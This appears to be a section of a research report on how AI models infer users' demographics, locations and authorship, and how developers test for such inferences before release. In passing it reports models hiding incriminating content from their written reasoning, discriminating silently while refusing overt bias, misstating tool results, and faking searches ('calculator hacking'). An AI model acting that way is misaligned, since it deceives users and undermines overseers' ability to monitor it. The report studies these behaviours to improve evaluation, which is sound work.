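A tester can examine a model's internal state instead of its answers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) did this in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* to find out whether models internally represent characteristics of the user. They examined four models whose internals are open to researchers: Magistral from France, Qwen3 from China, and GPT-OSS and the much smaller OLMo2 from the United States.

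They began with 2,500 artificial messages in which a user stated their gender, race and social class, each reduced to two values (male or female, Black or White, rich or poor). The messages also mentioned other people with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the method had to distinguish the user from the people the user talked about. A quarter of the messages were in languages other than English.

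A model processes text in layers, and after each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers. For each attribute, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo2.

That first result is not an inference, since the users had stated the answers. It shows only that the models keep track of what a user has disclosed. The informative step came next, when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied the same probes, without retraining them, to messages in which the user gave only an indirect clue:

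- **Names.** For Magistral, the probes separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.99, and surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.98.
- **Jobs.** When a user mentioned one of 50 occupations, the strength of the "female" signal followed the real share of women in that job. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.79 and 0.87 for the three larger models. For social class and real wages, it was lower, between 0.40 and 0.70.
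- **Tastes and possessions.** An earlier survey had asked 398 Americans to place 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered pairs of items the way people did 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% for class, where chance would be 50%.

A message from someone who calls herself Molly moves the model's internal state in the same direction as a message from someone who says she is a woman. This is stronger evidence that the model infers gender from the name than a probe trained directly on names would give, because that probe could learn the link between Molly and women itself.

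Some results were weaker than the averages. GPT-OSS was close to chance on the class associations of clothes and music, at 51% and 53%, while Magistral agreed with people on more than 80% of the same comparisons. Agreement with the survey also doesn't make a model accurate, because respondents reported cultural associations. A model that shares them will be wrong about poor people who love opera, for example. The occupation results are better grounded because they match real employment figures, but the model has still learned an average, so the signal would be wrong for a male nurse.

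Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared some of these associations with OLMo2's training data, which its developers have published. They used GPT-5 to label the gender of people mentioned doing various jobs and sports in a sample of that text. The share of women in each job or sport correlated with OLMo2's internal gender signal, at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. The researchers note that this doesn't prove cause, but it fits the explanation that models acquire such inferences by learning to predict text.

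### From signal to use

A probe can find information that a model never uses. For example, search systems represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers called a text embedding. Simple classifiers trained on embeddings of Reddit comments can predict the writer's gender and age better than a guess from base rates, though personality is harder to predict and the results vary between forums. A refusal test cannot detect this information because an embedding system doesn't answer in words. The presence of the information also doesn't prove that a chatbot reading the same comments would act on it.

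To test whether models use the signal, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed it. They replaced *h*, the model's internal state at one layer, with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction the probe found for an attribute and α sets the strength and sign of the change. When they asked the model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, increasing α along the race direction shifted the answers from one country to the other. Changing the gender signal shifted guesses of the user's first name between Luna and Max, and changing the class signal shifted guesses of their neighbourhood between the South Bronx and Manhattan.

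The model has to guess something about the user to answer these questions, so its picture of the user unsurprisingly affects its answers. Silent use is when that picture affects its answers to questions about something else. The researchers studied this by looking at the advice the model gives.

### Career advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models which of two jobs would suit the user, using 200 pairs that each had one job stereotypically associated with men and one with women. In one condition, the user stated their gender. In the other, the model's stored notes about the user included a sport they played, chosen because GPT-OSS or a similar model linked it to men or to women. The notes imitated the memory feature of commercial chatbots, which carries facts from one conversation to the next.

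When users stated their gender, GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context, but it answered when the notes contained a sport. If the sport was associated with men, it recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases. For sports associated with women, the paper reports a figure of 62.5%, labelled as the share of male-type jobs in the text but as the share of stereotypical recommendations in the chart. The share of male-type jobs was therefore 20 percentage points lower for these sports if the text is right, or 45 points lower, at 37.5%, if the chart is right. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the sport changed the advice in either case.

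The sport's effect inside GPT-5 is less certain. The researchers could not examine the model's internals, so they had to assume that it inferred gender from the sport, as the open models did. But a model could also respond to other traits that a sport suggests. It might recommend construction work to a boxer because boxers are strong. Researchers could separate these explanations by cancelling the gender signal inside GPT-OSS while it gives career advice and checking whether the sport still makes the same difference. The published interventions tested only the model's guesses about the user, not its career advice.

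Another, simpler possibility is that GPT-5 refused because it needed more information, not because it was declining to reason from gender. A user who says only "as a man" gives it almost nothing to base career advice on, while one who mentions playing a sport gives it a little more. Testing a prompt that mentions neither gender nor sport would help to settle this. If GPT-5 asked for context there too, its refusals would have little to do with demographics.

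The set-up also partly explains why GPT-5 didn't mention the sport. The model was instructed not to disclose its stored notes, and the user asked only for the name of the job, so it had no opportunity to explain what it was relying on. In ordinary use it might say so, and the user could then object.

A smaller experiment with first names avoids one of these problems, because a name has no bearing on fitness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put one of ten names in GPT-OSS's notes and asked it to suggest a sport, 50 times for each name. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for women's names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for men's. The difference was statistically significant, but it may not hold for other names, and the ten tested also hint at age and ethnicity. In practice, ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, according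 to the paper.

The study has broader limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The messages were artificial, the categories had two values each, and the names, jobs and survey were American. Together, the experiments are good evidence that open models represent a user's likely demographics from indirect clues, and reasonable evidence that such clues change the advice people get. They do not yet show that these representations cause the changes in advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do cite consistent evidence from Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models that refused openly racist questions still made discriminatory decisions based on a person's dialect.

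### A routine test of silent use

OpenAI already runs a test of this kind before releases. Its GPT-5.5 Instant card describes conversations in which a user gives their name and then makes an ordinary request, such as for a fairy tale. Only the name changes between versions, for example from Brian to Ashley. Another model, GPT-4o, rates whether the two answers differ in a way that reflects a harmful stereotype.

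OpenAI estimates how much more often a model's answers are biased for one gender than for the other. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101 and the previous version scored 0.0072, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI used more than 600 requests chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in an older model. It considers these requests about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divided the result by ten. Before that division, GPT-5.5 Instant's score was therefore about 0.10.

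This test measures behaviour directly, so it works even if nobody knows what happens inside the model. But it covers only a narrow part of silent use. The only clue is a first name and the only attribute is gender, so the test would not detect advice that changed because a model had inferred someone's income or illness. It also counts only harmful differences, which may exclude suggesting zumba to Ashley and powerlifting to Brian, although both users might want to know why they got different answers. Averaging over hundreds of varied requests can also hide a large effect in one area, such as careers.

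Reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer is becoming a less dependable way to catch silent use. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A mention of the user's likely age in the reasoning is useful evidence, but the age may affect the answer even when the reasoning leaves it out. Testers can rule that out only by changing the clue to the user's age and comparing the answers.

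### What the newest system cards test

Developers' published tests now cover models' inferences about people less directly than OpenAI's did in 2023. The table shows which tests measure how accurate these inferences are and which measure how often models refuse to make them.

| Tests | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, images (September 2023) | Yes | Yes |
| o3 and o4-mini, image safety (April 2025) | No | Yes |
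| GPT-5.5 Instant, image safety (May 2026) | No | No |
| GPT-5.6, image safety (July 2026) | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, image safety (September 2026) | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tracking and surveillance (September 2026) | No | Not separately |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 | Unclear | Unclear |

The image tests for GPT-5.5 Instant combine text and pictures in requests that OpenAI does not allow, covering hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The share of outputs that did not break the rules ranged from 96.9% to 99.0%. None of these categories covers working out who someone is, where they live or what they are like.

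OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appears to use the same set of image tests, and reports that the new models scored about the same as earlier ones. OpenAI ran the tests again for GPT-6 Astra, which mostly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal and a harmless answer both count as safe in these tests, so the score does not show how often the model refused. The score also would not fall if a model correctly worked out a stranger's home town from an innocent-looking request. OpenAI also replays past conversations with a new model to predict how often the model will break the rules, but for GPT-5.6 OpenAI left out conversations containing images.

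OpenAI may have stopped reporting refusals of personal inferences because the scores had little room to improve. GPT-4V refused 100% of ungrounded requests in 2023, and o3 scored 99% on ordinary ones in 2025. OpenAI has retired other tests for that reason, including two older tests for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. That reason would not justify omitting accuracy, which had much more room to improve for many attributes and has kept rising.

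Anthropic's tests of long conversations about tracking and surveillance are closer to the subject. They measure how safely the model handles a user who seems to want to monitor somebody. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on them than Claude Opus 5, though it improved on conversations about biological weapons. The worse result could mean that the model helps more readily, that its help is more useful, or both. Repeating the conversations with a helpful-only version, as Anthropic did for influence campaigns, would help separate these two explanations. The conversations also start from a suspicious request, whereas someone who asks where a holiday photo was taken gives the model little reason for suspicion.

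It is unclear whether the cards for the newest flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, include any test of inferences about people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks capabilities in three categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Personal inference is not one of them, so no formal threshold would require OpenAI to measure it as thoroughly. Much of the public evidence on what current models can infer comes from other sources, such as Desai and colleagues' tests of authorship, Bellingcat's tests with holiday photos and Anthropic's separate study of photo locations.

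## Finding unintended inferences before release

A test of a model has to specify which inference it measures. To score guesses about where people took their photos, for example, testers must first decide that location matters and collect photos with known locations. Developers do not aim for unintended inferences, so their tests are likely to leave some out.

A developer can miss a model's ability to make an unintended inference because nobody has thought of it, because outside researchers have described it but the developer has not tested for it, or because the developer tested an older model and assumed that the result still held.

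To discover an inference, a tester needs an input that contains the clue, a question that prompts the model to guess, and a way to check the guess. For example, a model may correctly guess that a retired nurse wrote a letter, but a tester who does not know the writer cannot tell whether the guess is right. Discovery methods differ mainly in which of these three they supply.

### Lists from privacy law and threat modelling

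The easiest method is to take an existing list of sensitive facts and write a test for each. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to eight kinds of data: ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, health, and sex life or orientation. Testing for each of these in text, photos and speech takes 24 tests.

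A legal list of sensitive data reflects what lawmakers considered harmful when they wrote it. The GDPR's eight categories leave out income, age, home address and the authorship of an anonymous text, although the law still protects these as ordinary personal data. California's law does list precise location.

Threat modelling starts from the system instead of a list of facts. According to *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026), one of the most widely used methods for privacy is LINDDUN, named after the initials of seven types of threat:

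- linking pieces of data about a person
- identifying the person
- non-repudiation, which means the person can no longer deny something
- detecting that something about the person exists
- data disclosure
- unawareness and unintervenability, where people don't know what happens to their data or cannot influence it
- non-compliance with rules

An analyst first draws a diagram of how data flows through the system. For a chatbot that accepts photos, the diagram might show a user uploading a picture, the model describing it, a search engine receiving a query, and an answer going back to the user. The analyst then asks whether each type of threat could arise at each point. A "threat tree" for each type breaks the general threat down into specific causes. For example, the tree for "identifying" might include "the user asks who wrote an anonymous letter", which the analyst can turn into a test.

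LINDDUN was designed for ordinary software. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) points out that it was not designed around the architecture of generative AI systems, and adapts it to them. Related methods include PRIAM, which estimates how severe each risk is, and PLOT4AI, a set of cards describing threats from AI systems.

Threat modelling identifies inferences that a model might make, but does not show whether it can make them. The line about the anonymous letter would be the same whether a model could name 1% of authors or half of them, so a developer still has to run the test. A thorough analysis may also produce hundreds of such lines, most of them for inferences the model cannot make.

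The analyst also has to imagine that the input could reveal the attribute. Few people would have expected a chest X-ray to reveal a patient's race before Gichoya and colleagues trained a classifier to detect it. An analyst could avoid missing such links by testing every input for every attribute, including pairs that seem absurd, but the number of tests then grows quickly.

### Open-ended exploration by outside testers

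In red teaming, people probe a model for weaknesses before release. In exploratory red teaming, they do this without a fixed list of questions. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours in its outline of a developer's safety framework.

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They tested it in four phases from early March to late June 2024. First, 10 people tried an unfinished version that accepted speech and text. Then 30 tried a version with early safeguards that also accepted images. In the third phase, 65 people tested later versions, and finally 65 tested near-final versions in the iPhone app, with live audio and video.

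OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and try to break the safeguards. They covered ungrounded inferences, sensitive traits, private information, location and the identification of people, among many other subjects. OpenAI then turned some of their findings into scored tests. One of its tests checks whether GPT-4o refuses to identify a speaker by voice. An early version refused 83% of the time, and the released version refused 98% of the time.

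Exploratory testing can also find behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. OpenAI added a separate filter that cuts off the reply if the voice doesn't match an approved one.

Outside testers are well placed to find inferences about people because they can use their own photos and writing, and they know the right answers. But they will find an inference only if one of them thinks to test for it. If one tester in 50 would try a particular inference, the chance that at least one person tries it is 18% with ten testers, 73% with 65 and 87% with 100. These figures assume that the testers think independently. People recruited from similar backgrounds will tend to overlook the same inferences, so adding more of them helps less than adding independent testers would.

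The developer also has to decide whether a tester's discovery matters. OpenAI wrote that it had found no risks in GPT-4o's text and image abilities beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. The following spring, users noticed that GPT-4o was often as good as o3 at working out where photos were taken. Perhaps the testers hadn't examined this ability closely, or perhaps they had and OpenAI regarded the result as already known.

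### What early users ask for

A developer can release a model to a limited group and study what they do with it, instead of asking testers to imagine uses. OpenAI gave more than a thousand people early access to GPT-4V for three months in 2023. It analysed part of the traffic from July and August to learn how people used the model to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs.

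In the sample, 20% of prompts asked for a general explanation or description of a picture, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Closer review found requests that raised privacy and medical concerns, including attempts to learn about people's health from their photos. OpenAI used what it learned to refine its tests and safeguards.

This method provides realistic inputs and questions with little extra work, but it rarely provides the correct answers. A developer who sees a user ask where a photo was taken usually can't tell whether the model's reply was right. Users who already know the answer sometimes say so, and repeated surprised replies would be a useful warning.

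Traffic also includes only the requests people thought to make. Early users may not suspect that a model can recognize an author from a paragraph, and a stalker has little reason to ask for help in a small trial that the developer is watching. A developer can also easily miss rare uses. If a developer reads 10,000 requests and finds none of a certain kind, the true share could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 requests a day for a product that handles ten million.

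### One model testing another

Automated capability discovery replaces the human explorer with a model. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call one model the scientist and the other the subject. The same model can play both roles. The process runs in a loop:

1. The scientist reads a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones.
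2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes code that contains the instructions and the scoring. It can revise the proposal up to five times after seeing how the subject does.
3. Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and a model decides whether the new one is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts each accepted task several times. The archive records a capability if it usually succeeds and a failure if it usually doesn't.

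With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost $450 and produced 1,330 new kinds of task, about 34 cents each. Even near the end, about a fifth of the proposals were new. Human judges considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very hard tasks.

The 1,330 tasks fell into 25 groups, such as logic puzzles, legal interpretation and recipes. None of the groups was about working out facts about a real person. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, often on subjects like quantum-inspired biology and alien languages, but again none of the groups was about personal inference. The larger groups could still contain a few such tasks.

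The gap probably comes from the design. The scientist had no photos and was instructed not to use the internet or read files, so it had to invent every input. An invented letter has no real author, so there is no true age or home town to check the subject's guesses against. If the scientist also supplied the answer, the score would measure only whether the two models share the same assumptions.

Some of the successes Lu and colleagues highlighted show how hard it can be to check a model's answers. In one, GPT-4o described a pyramid with a flat base that was 3 units high from base to tip and 5 units high in total, which is impossible. In another, GPT-4o solved a puzzle presented as a variant of Einstein's riddle, but the puzzle matches the widely published zebra puzzle almost word for word, so the model may have remembered the solution. Anyone looking for unintended inferences would also have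 to rule out wrong answers that sound right and memorized answers.

Someone also has to pick the important discoveries out of thousands. Lu and colleagues first asked online participants which tasks were surprising, but the participants marked about 37% of the tasks, which was too many. Asking the model to predict what people would find surprising did not work well either, so the researchers selected the discoveries by hand.

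A developer could fix part of this by giving the scientist real material. Suppose 500 volunteers each supply some writing and photos and answer 200 questions about themselves. The scientist could then propose which answers a model might infer from which inputs, and software could check the guesses. Testing 200 attributes at the usual 5% significance level would yield about ten false discoveries even if the model could infer nothing, so the developer would need a second group of volunteers to confirm the findings. The method would also miss any fact that the questionnaire left out.

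### Extrapolating from general scores

If models that do better on general tests also make better inferences about people, a developer could use its next model's general scores to predict how well it will make those inferences. Tömekçe and colleagues' study of Reddit photos offers some evidence for this link, since models ranked in nearly the same order on both.

Such predictions depend partly on abilities improving smoothly as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities do not. They described tasks on which smaller models scored about as well as random guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

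Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If an answer counts only when all ten digits are right, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will succeed on only 11% of the problems, and one that gets each digit right 95% of the time will succeed on 60%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new ability. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, several of the jumps became gradual improvements.

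The same thing can happen with location. Suppose each new model's median error is a tenth of its predecessor's, and about two thirds of each model's errors fall within a factor of ten of its own median.

| Median error | Guesses within 25 km | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 km | 27% | 2% |
| 10 km | 65% | 16% |
| 1 km | 92% | 50% |

A tester who recorded only the last column would see almost nothing for two generations and then a rapid rise. Tracking the median error as well would have allowed the tester to anticipate the rise.

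Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore encouraging for forecasting, but only where someone already measures the underlying skill. The jump still matters to a person whose home a stranger can now find.

Some jumps appear under any metric because something other than the model's general skill has changed. Web search made o3 much more accurate in Luo and colleagues' small test with street images, and a forecast based on the scores of models without search would have missed this gain. General progress can also improve one kind of inference much more than another. Fable 5.2 improved on Opus 5.5 far more at naming Reddit commenters than at naming conference reviewers.

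Extrapolating from earlier test scores cannot reveal an ability that nobody has identified, because that ability has no earlier scores. Extrapolation is more useful for deciding when to repeat old tests of personal inference, such as after a large rise in a model's visual reasoning score or the addition of a new tool.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's newest method, deployment simulation, predicts how a model will behave after release by giving it real conversations that people had with an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

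1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the older model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and count how often each occurs. These counts are the forecast.
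5. After release, run the same grading on real traffic and compare.

The developer doesn't have to write any prompts, and the simulated conversations give the model few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it answered yes for 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of those from standard tests.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across the series, the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate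 would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for OpenAI's older tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show both promise and problems. The researchers improved their method after the model's release but finalized these forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
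|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

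Most of the largest errors occurred because the simulated environment did not match the real one, especially when the model used tools. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI applied the method before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, replaying conversations from GPT-5.5 with the new flagship, Sol. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. The accompanying median error of 1.2 times measures how faithful the replay is, not how accurate this forecast was. OpenAI obtained it by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the result with that model's known behaviour. The error of the GPT-5.6 forecast also depends on how users' requests change, and OpenAI could measure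 it only after release.

This process could miss unintended inferences. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI left out every conversation that included images or other media. It also counted only content that its rules already disallowed. If a user had pasted in a neighbour's message, a reply that correctly inferred the neighbour's illness would have counted only if it broke one of those rules.

The third step's search for new misbehaviour leaves this gap open because it covers only misalignment, such as deceiving the user. A model that helpfully answers a question about a stranger isn't misaligned in that sense. None of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked covers personal inference. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and again counted signs of misaligned behaviour.

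OpenAI writes that the method could in principle simulate any property of a deployed model. A developer could include pictures and add a category for replies that state personal facts the user did not supply. This would measure how often the model makes such statements in ordinary use, which no published test does. The developer still would not know how many of the statements are true, because OpenAI removes identifying information from the conversations before studying them, and a tester would need much of that information to check the answers. The test would also intrude on users' privacy, since the developer would have to examine their private photos.

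Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown behaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated that with about 700,000 conversations they could rule out new kinds of misalignment only at rates above roughly one in 35,000, assuming that their search notices anything that appears at least ten times. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average. If one message in a million asks who wrote a text, there is an even chance that a sample of 700,000 will contain no such message.

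The most basic difficulty is that people ask a model for things they believe it can do, so conversations with the old model will contain few requests for an ability it lacked, even if such requests become popular a week after the new model's release. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model offers its users.

Outsiders can run a rougher version with public data. The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An independent group could therefore look for personal inferences in text without waiting for a developer, though the conversations would be several years old.

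### Two abilities in hindsight

In April 2025, o3's ability to work out where photos were taken surprised the public soon after the model's release, as did Claude Opus 4.7's ability to name the authors of texts in April 2026. No published study appears to examine which method would have revealed these abilities before release. The judgements in the table are this report's own analysis and assume that each method is applied as its users have described it.

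| Method | Location, April 2025 | Author naming, April 2026 | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and threat models | Yes | Yes from a threat model, no from the GDPR's list | A few days, plus a small test |
| Outside testers | Very likely | Only if some had published a lot | Hundreds of hours of work |
| Early users' requests | Likely | Unlikely | Low if a trial is already running |
| Automated discovery | No | No | About $450 a run |
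| Extrapolation | Partly | Only with earlier scores | Almost nothing |
| Deployment simulation | No | Probably not | High at first, then mostly computing |

The evidence is strongest for location. OpenAI had listed it as a privacy concern in 2023 and had a test for it, so it already knew of the risk. It needed to repeat the test on o3 with tools switched on, and to record how far each guess was from the true location instead of whether the model named the right city. Tömekçe and colleagues' $12 run and Bellingcat's tests with staff holiday photos suggest this would have cost little.

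Outside testers would very likely have noticed the model's skill at locating photos too, since ordinary users noticed it within days and without instructions. Some testers may well have noticed it before the release. Early users' requests would probably have hinted at it, because "where is this?" was already a common question in 2023. OpenAI could have seen from general scores that the skill was improving, but not how much cropping and searching would add.

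Automated discovery would have failed because the published version works only with text. Deployment simulation as OpenAI ran it for GPT-5.6 would also have failed, because it excluded images. Even if it had included images, the old conversations would have come from models that could not search the web while examining a photo, and the simulation would have needed to imitate web search realistically.

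The case for threat modelling is fairly good for author naming. Identifying people is one of LINDDUN's seven threats, researchers have studied writing style for decades, and AIDBench tested language models on authorship in 2024. A developer who took the threat seriously could have asked 100 consenting writers for three unpublished texts each. Sending 300 short requests to a model costs very little, so recruiting the writers would have been the main expense. The writers would have needed to range from unknown to famous, because Desai and colleagues later found that success depends heavily on how much of a person's writing is online.

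That dependence makes exploration unreliable here. Suppose that five of 100 testers have published enough for a model to recognize them, and that each has a one-in-five chance of trying the model on their own unpublished work. The chance that anyone discovers the ability is 67%. With ten such writers, it rises to 89%, so a developer could improve its odds cheaply by recruiting a few more journalists and bloggers. The one-in-five figure is a guess, but Piper's experience shows that a single well-known writer with an unpublished column can be enough.

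Early users' requests are less promising, since most people have no reason to ask a model who wrote their own text. Deployment simulation would at least have included the right kind of input. But requests to name an author may be very rare, naming one breaks no rule on the list, and a grader could not have told whether the name was correct. An automated scientist that writes all its own texts could test only whether the model being tested recognizes famous passages, which would measure memorization.

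Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. "Identify the author" stands out on a list of 300 possible threats now that it has come true, but a developer in early 2026 would have had to pick it out without knowing that. The two cases also became famous because users could see the results. An inference that nobody can easily check, such as a guess about a stranger's health, might have appeared at the same time without anyone noticing, and a comparison based on famous cases can't show how well each method would find that kind of inference.

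A fairer trial would use abilities that researchers have already measured but not yet published. Several teams, each using a different method, would examine the same model with the same budget and without knowing the researchers' findings. The organizers would then count how many of these abilities each team discovered and how many false alarms it raised.

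## Deciding whether a measured ability is a risk

When a developer discovers that a new model can identify who wrote anonymous texts, it needs more than the accuracy score to decide whether to release the model. An inference usually harms someone only if another person asks for it and acts on it. The model adds to that harm only if that person could not have found the answer as easily another way. The tests described so far measure how often models are right, but not who would ask or what those people could do without the model.

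### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. The paper concerns open models, which anyone can download, but the steps work for any new ability. The table applies them to unmasking a pseudonymous account.

| Step | What an assessor would need to know |
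|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who wants the name, such as an abusive ex-partner or an employer, and what they already know |
| Existing risk | How often such people succeed with search engines or hired investigators |
| Existing defences | How far platform rules, harassment laws and the writer's own caution prevent it |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How many more writers they identify with a model |
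| Ease of new defences | Whether websites and model providers can detect or slow the searches |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether results from people who linked their own accounts hold for people who hide |

Comparing a model with existing tools can lower an estimate of its risk. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the web, and the paper cites two studies in which models did not significantly improve people's access to it. Existing defences can also cover a new threat, as when email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Personal inference has no equivalent filter, because it happens on the searcher's side and the person it is about may never find out.

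The paper checked seven earlier analyses of misuse, such as phishing and voice cloning, and found that five left out at least one step. Studies of personal inference also have gaps. They mostly compare models with people, but a better test of marginal risk would compare people who have a model with people who have only a search engine.

Whether an ability counts as a risk also depends on the baseline. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its new model, concludes that with safeguards the model does not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. Such a comparison can miss a gradual increase. If each release makes a search for a stranger 20% more likely to succeed, no single increase may seem alarming, but after five releases the success rate is about 2.5 times as high. Comparing the latest model with a world without such models would reveal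 the increase. The narrower comparison still helps in deciding whether to release a model, since withholding it protects few people if a rival already offers the same ability.

### The cost argument

Lermen and colleagues argue that models endanger pseudonymous writers mainly by making investigation cheap. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People's ordinary posts contain clues that a skilled investigator could use to identify them.
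2. Most people were safe because such an investigation cost too much.
3. Models can use the same clues at a small fraction of the cost.
4. Some people who would not pay for an investigator would use a model.
5. Therefore more people are exposed, even if no model is better than a skilled investigator.

The first premise is well supported, because the models in these experiments relied largely on jobs, places and interests that people had mentioned themselves. The second is an old idea that American lawyers call practical obscurity. In 1989, the US Supreme Court refused to let journalists obtain the FBI's compiled criminal record of a private citizen, although local courthouses might hold the individual entries as public records. The court recognized that people have more privacy when their records are scattered than when they are compiled in a single summary. Besides cost, some would-be stalkers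 were held back by a lack of investigative skill or by fear of asking an investigator for help.

The evidence for the third premise is good but indirect. Each search in Lermen and colleagues' main experiment cost a few dollars. They write that the same work could take an investigator hours, but they did not have investigators try it. The fourth premise has the least evidence, because it concerns how people would use a cheap tool rather than what the tool can do.

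An invented example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose that each of 10,000 pseudonymous accounts has one person who wants to know who runs it. Of these people, 100 would pay an investigator $500, and the investigator succeeds 80% of the time, so 80 writers lose their anonymity without a model. Now suppose a model costs $4 and succeeds 40% of the time. If another 2,900 people are willing to use it, they identify 1,160 more writers, even though the model succeeds half as often as the investigator. If only 50 more people are willing, they identify 20.

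### Objections to the cost argument

Models now do much of the work of deciding what to search for and judging the results, which a search engine leaves to its user. This difference weakens the objection that search engines had already made investigation easy, as when Ena Matsuoka's stalker found her home years before the current models existed. But the objection does expose a weakness in the evidence, since Lermen and colleagues' agent also relied on a search engine.

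Another objection is that models make too many mistakes to be useful. This is persuasive for searches of whole populations, where most matches would be false. It is weaker when someone has a short list of suspects and can check each answer. Some uses also tolerate errors. An advertiser loses little by guessing wrong, and a fraudster can move on to the next target. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI agents gathered public information about people and used it to write personalized phishing emails. The profiles were comprehensive for 88% of targets, and people clicked on the links about as often as when human experts wrote the emails. The click rate is closer to a measure of harm than an accuracy score is, although the experiment did not involve identifying anonymous people.

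Mistakes can also harm uninvolved people. If the model in the invented example names the wrong person in 5% of the 2,900 searches, 145 people could face harassment over something they did not write.

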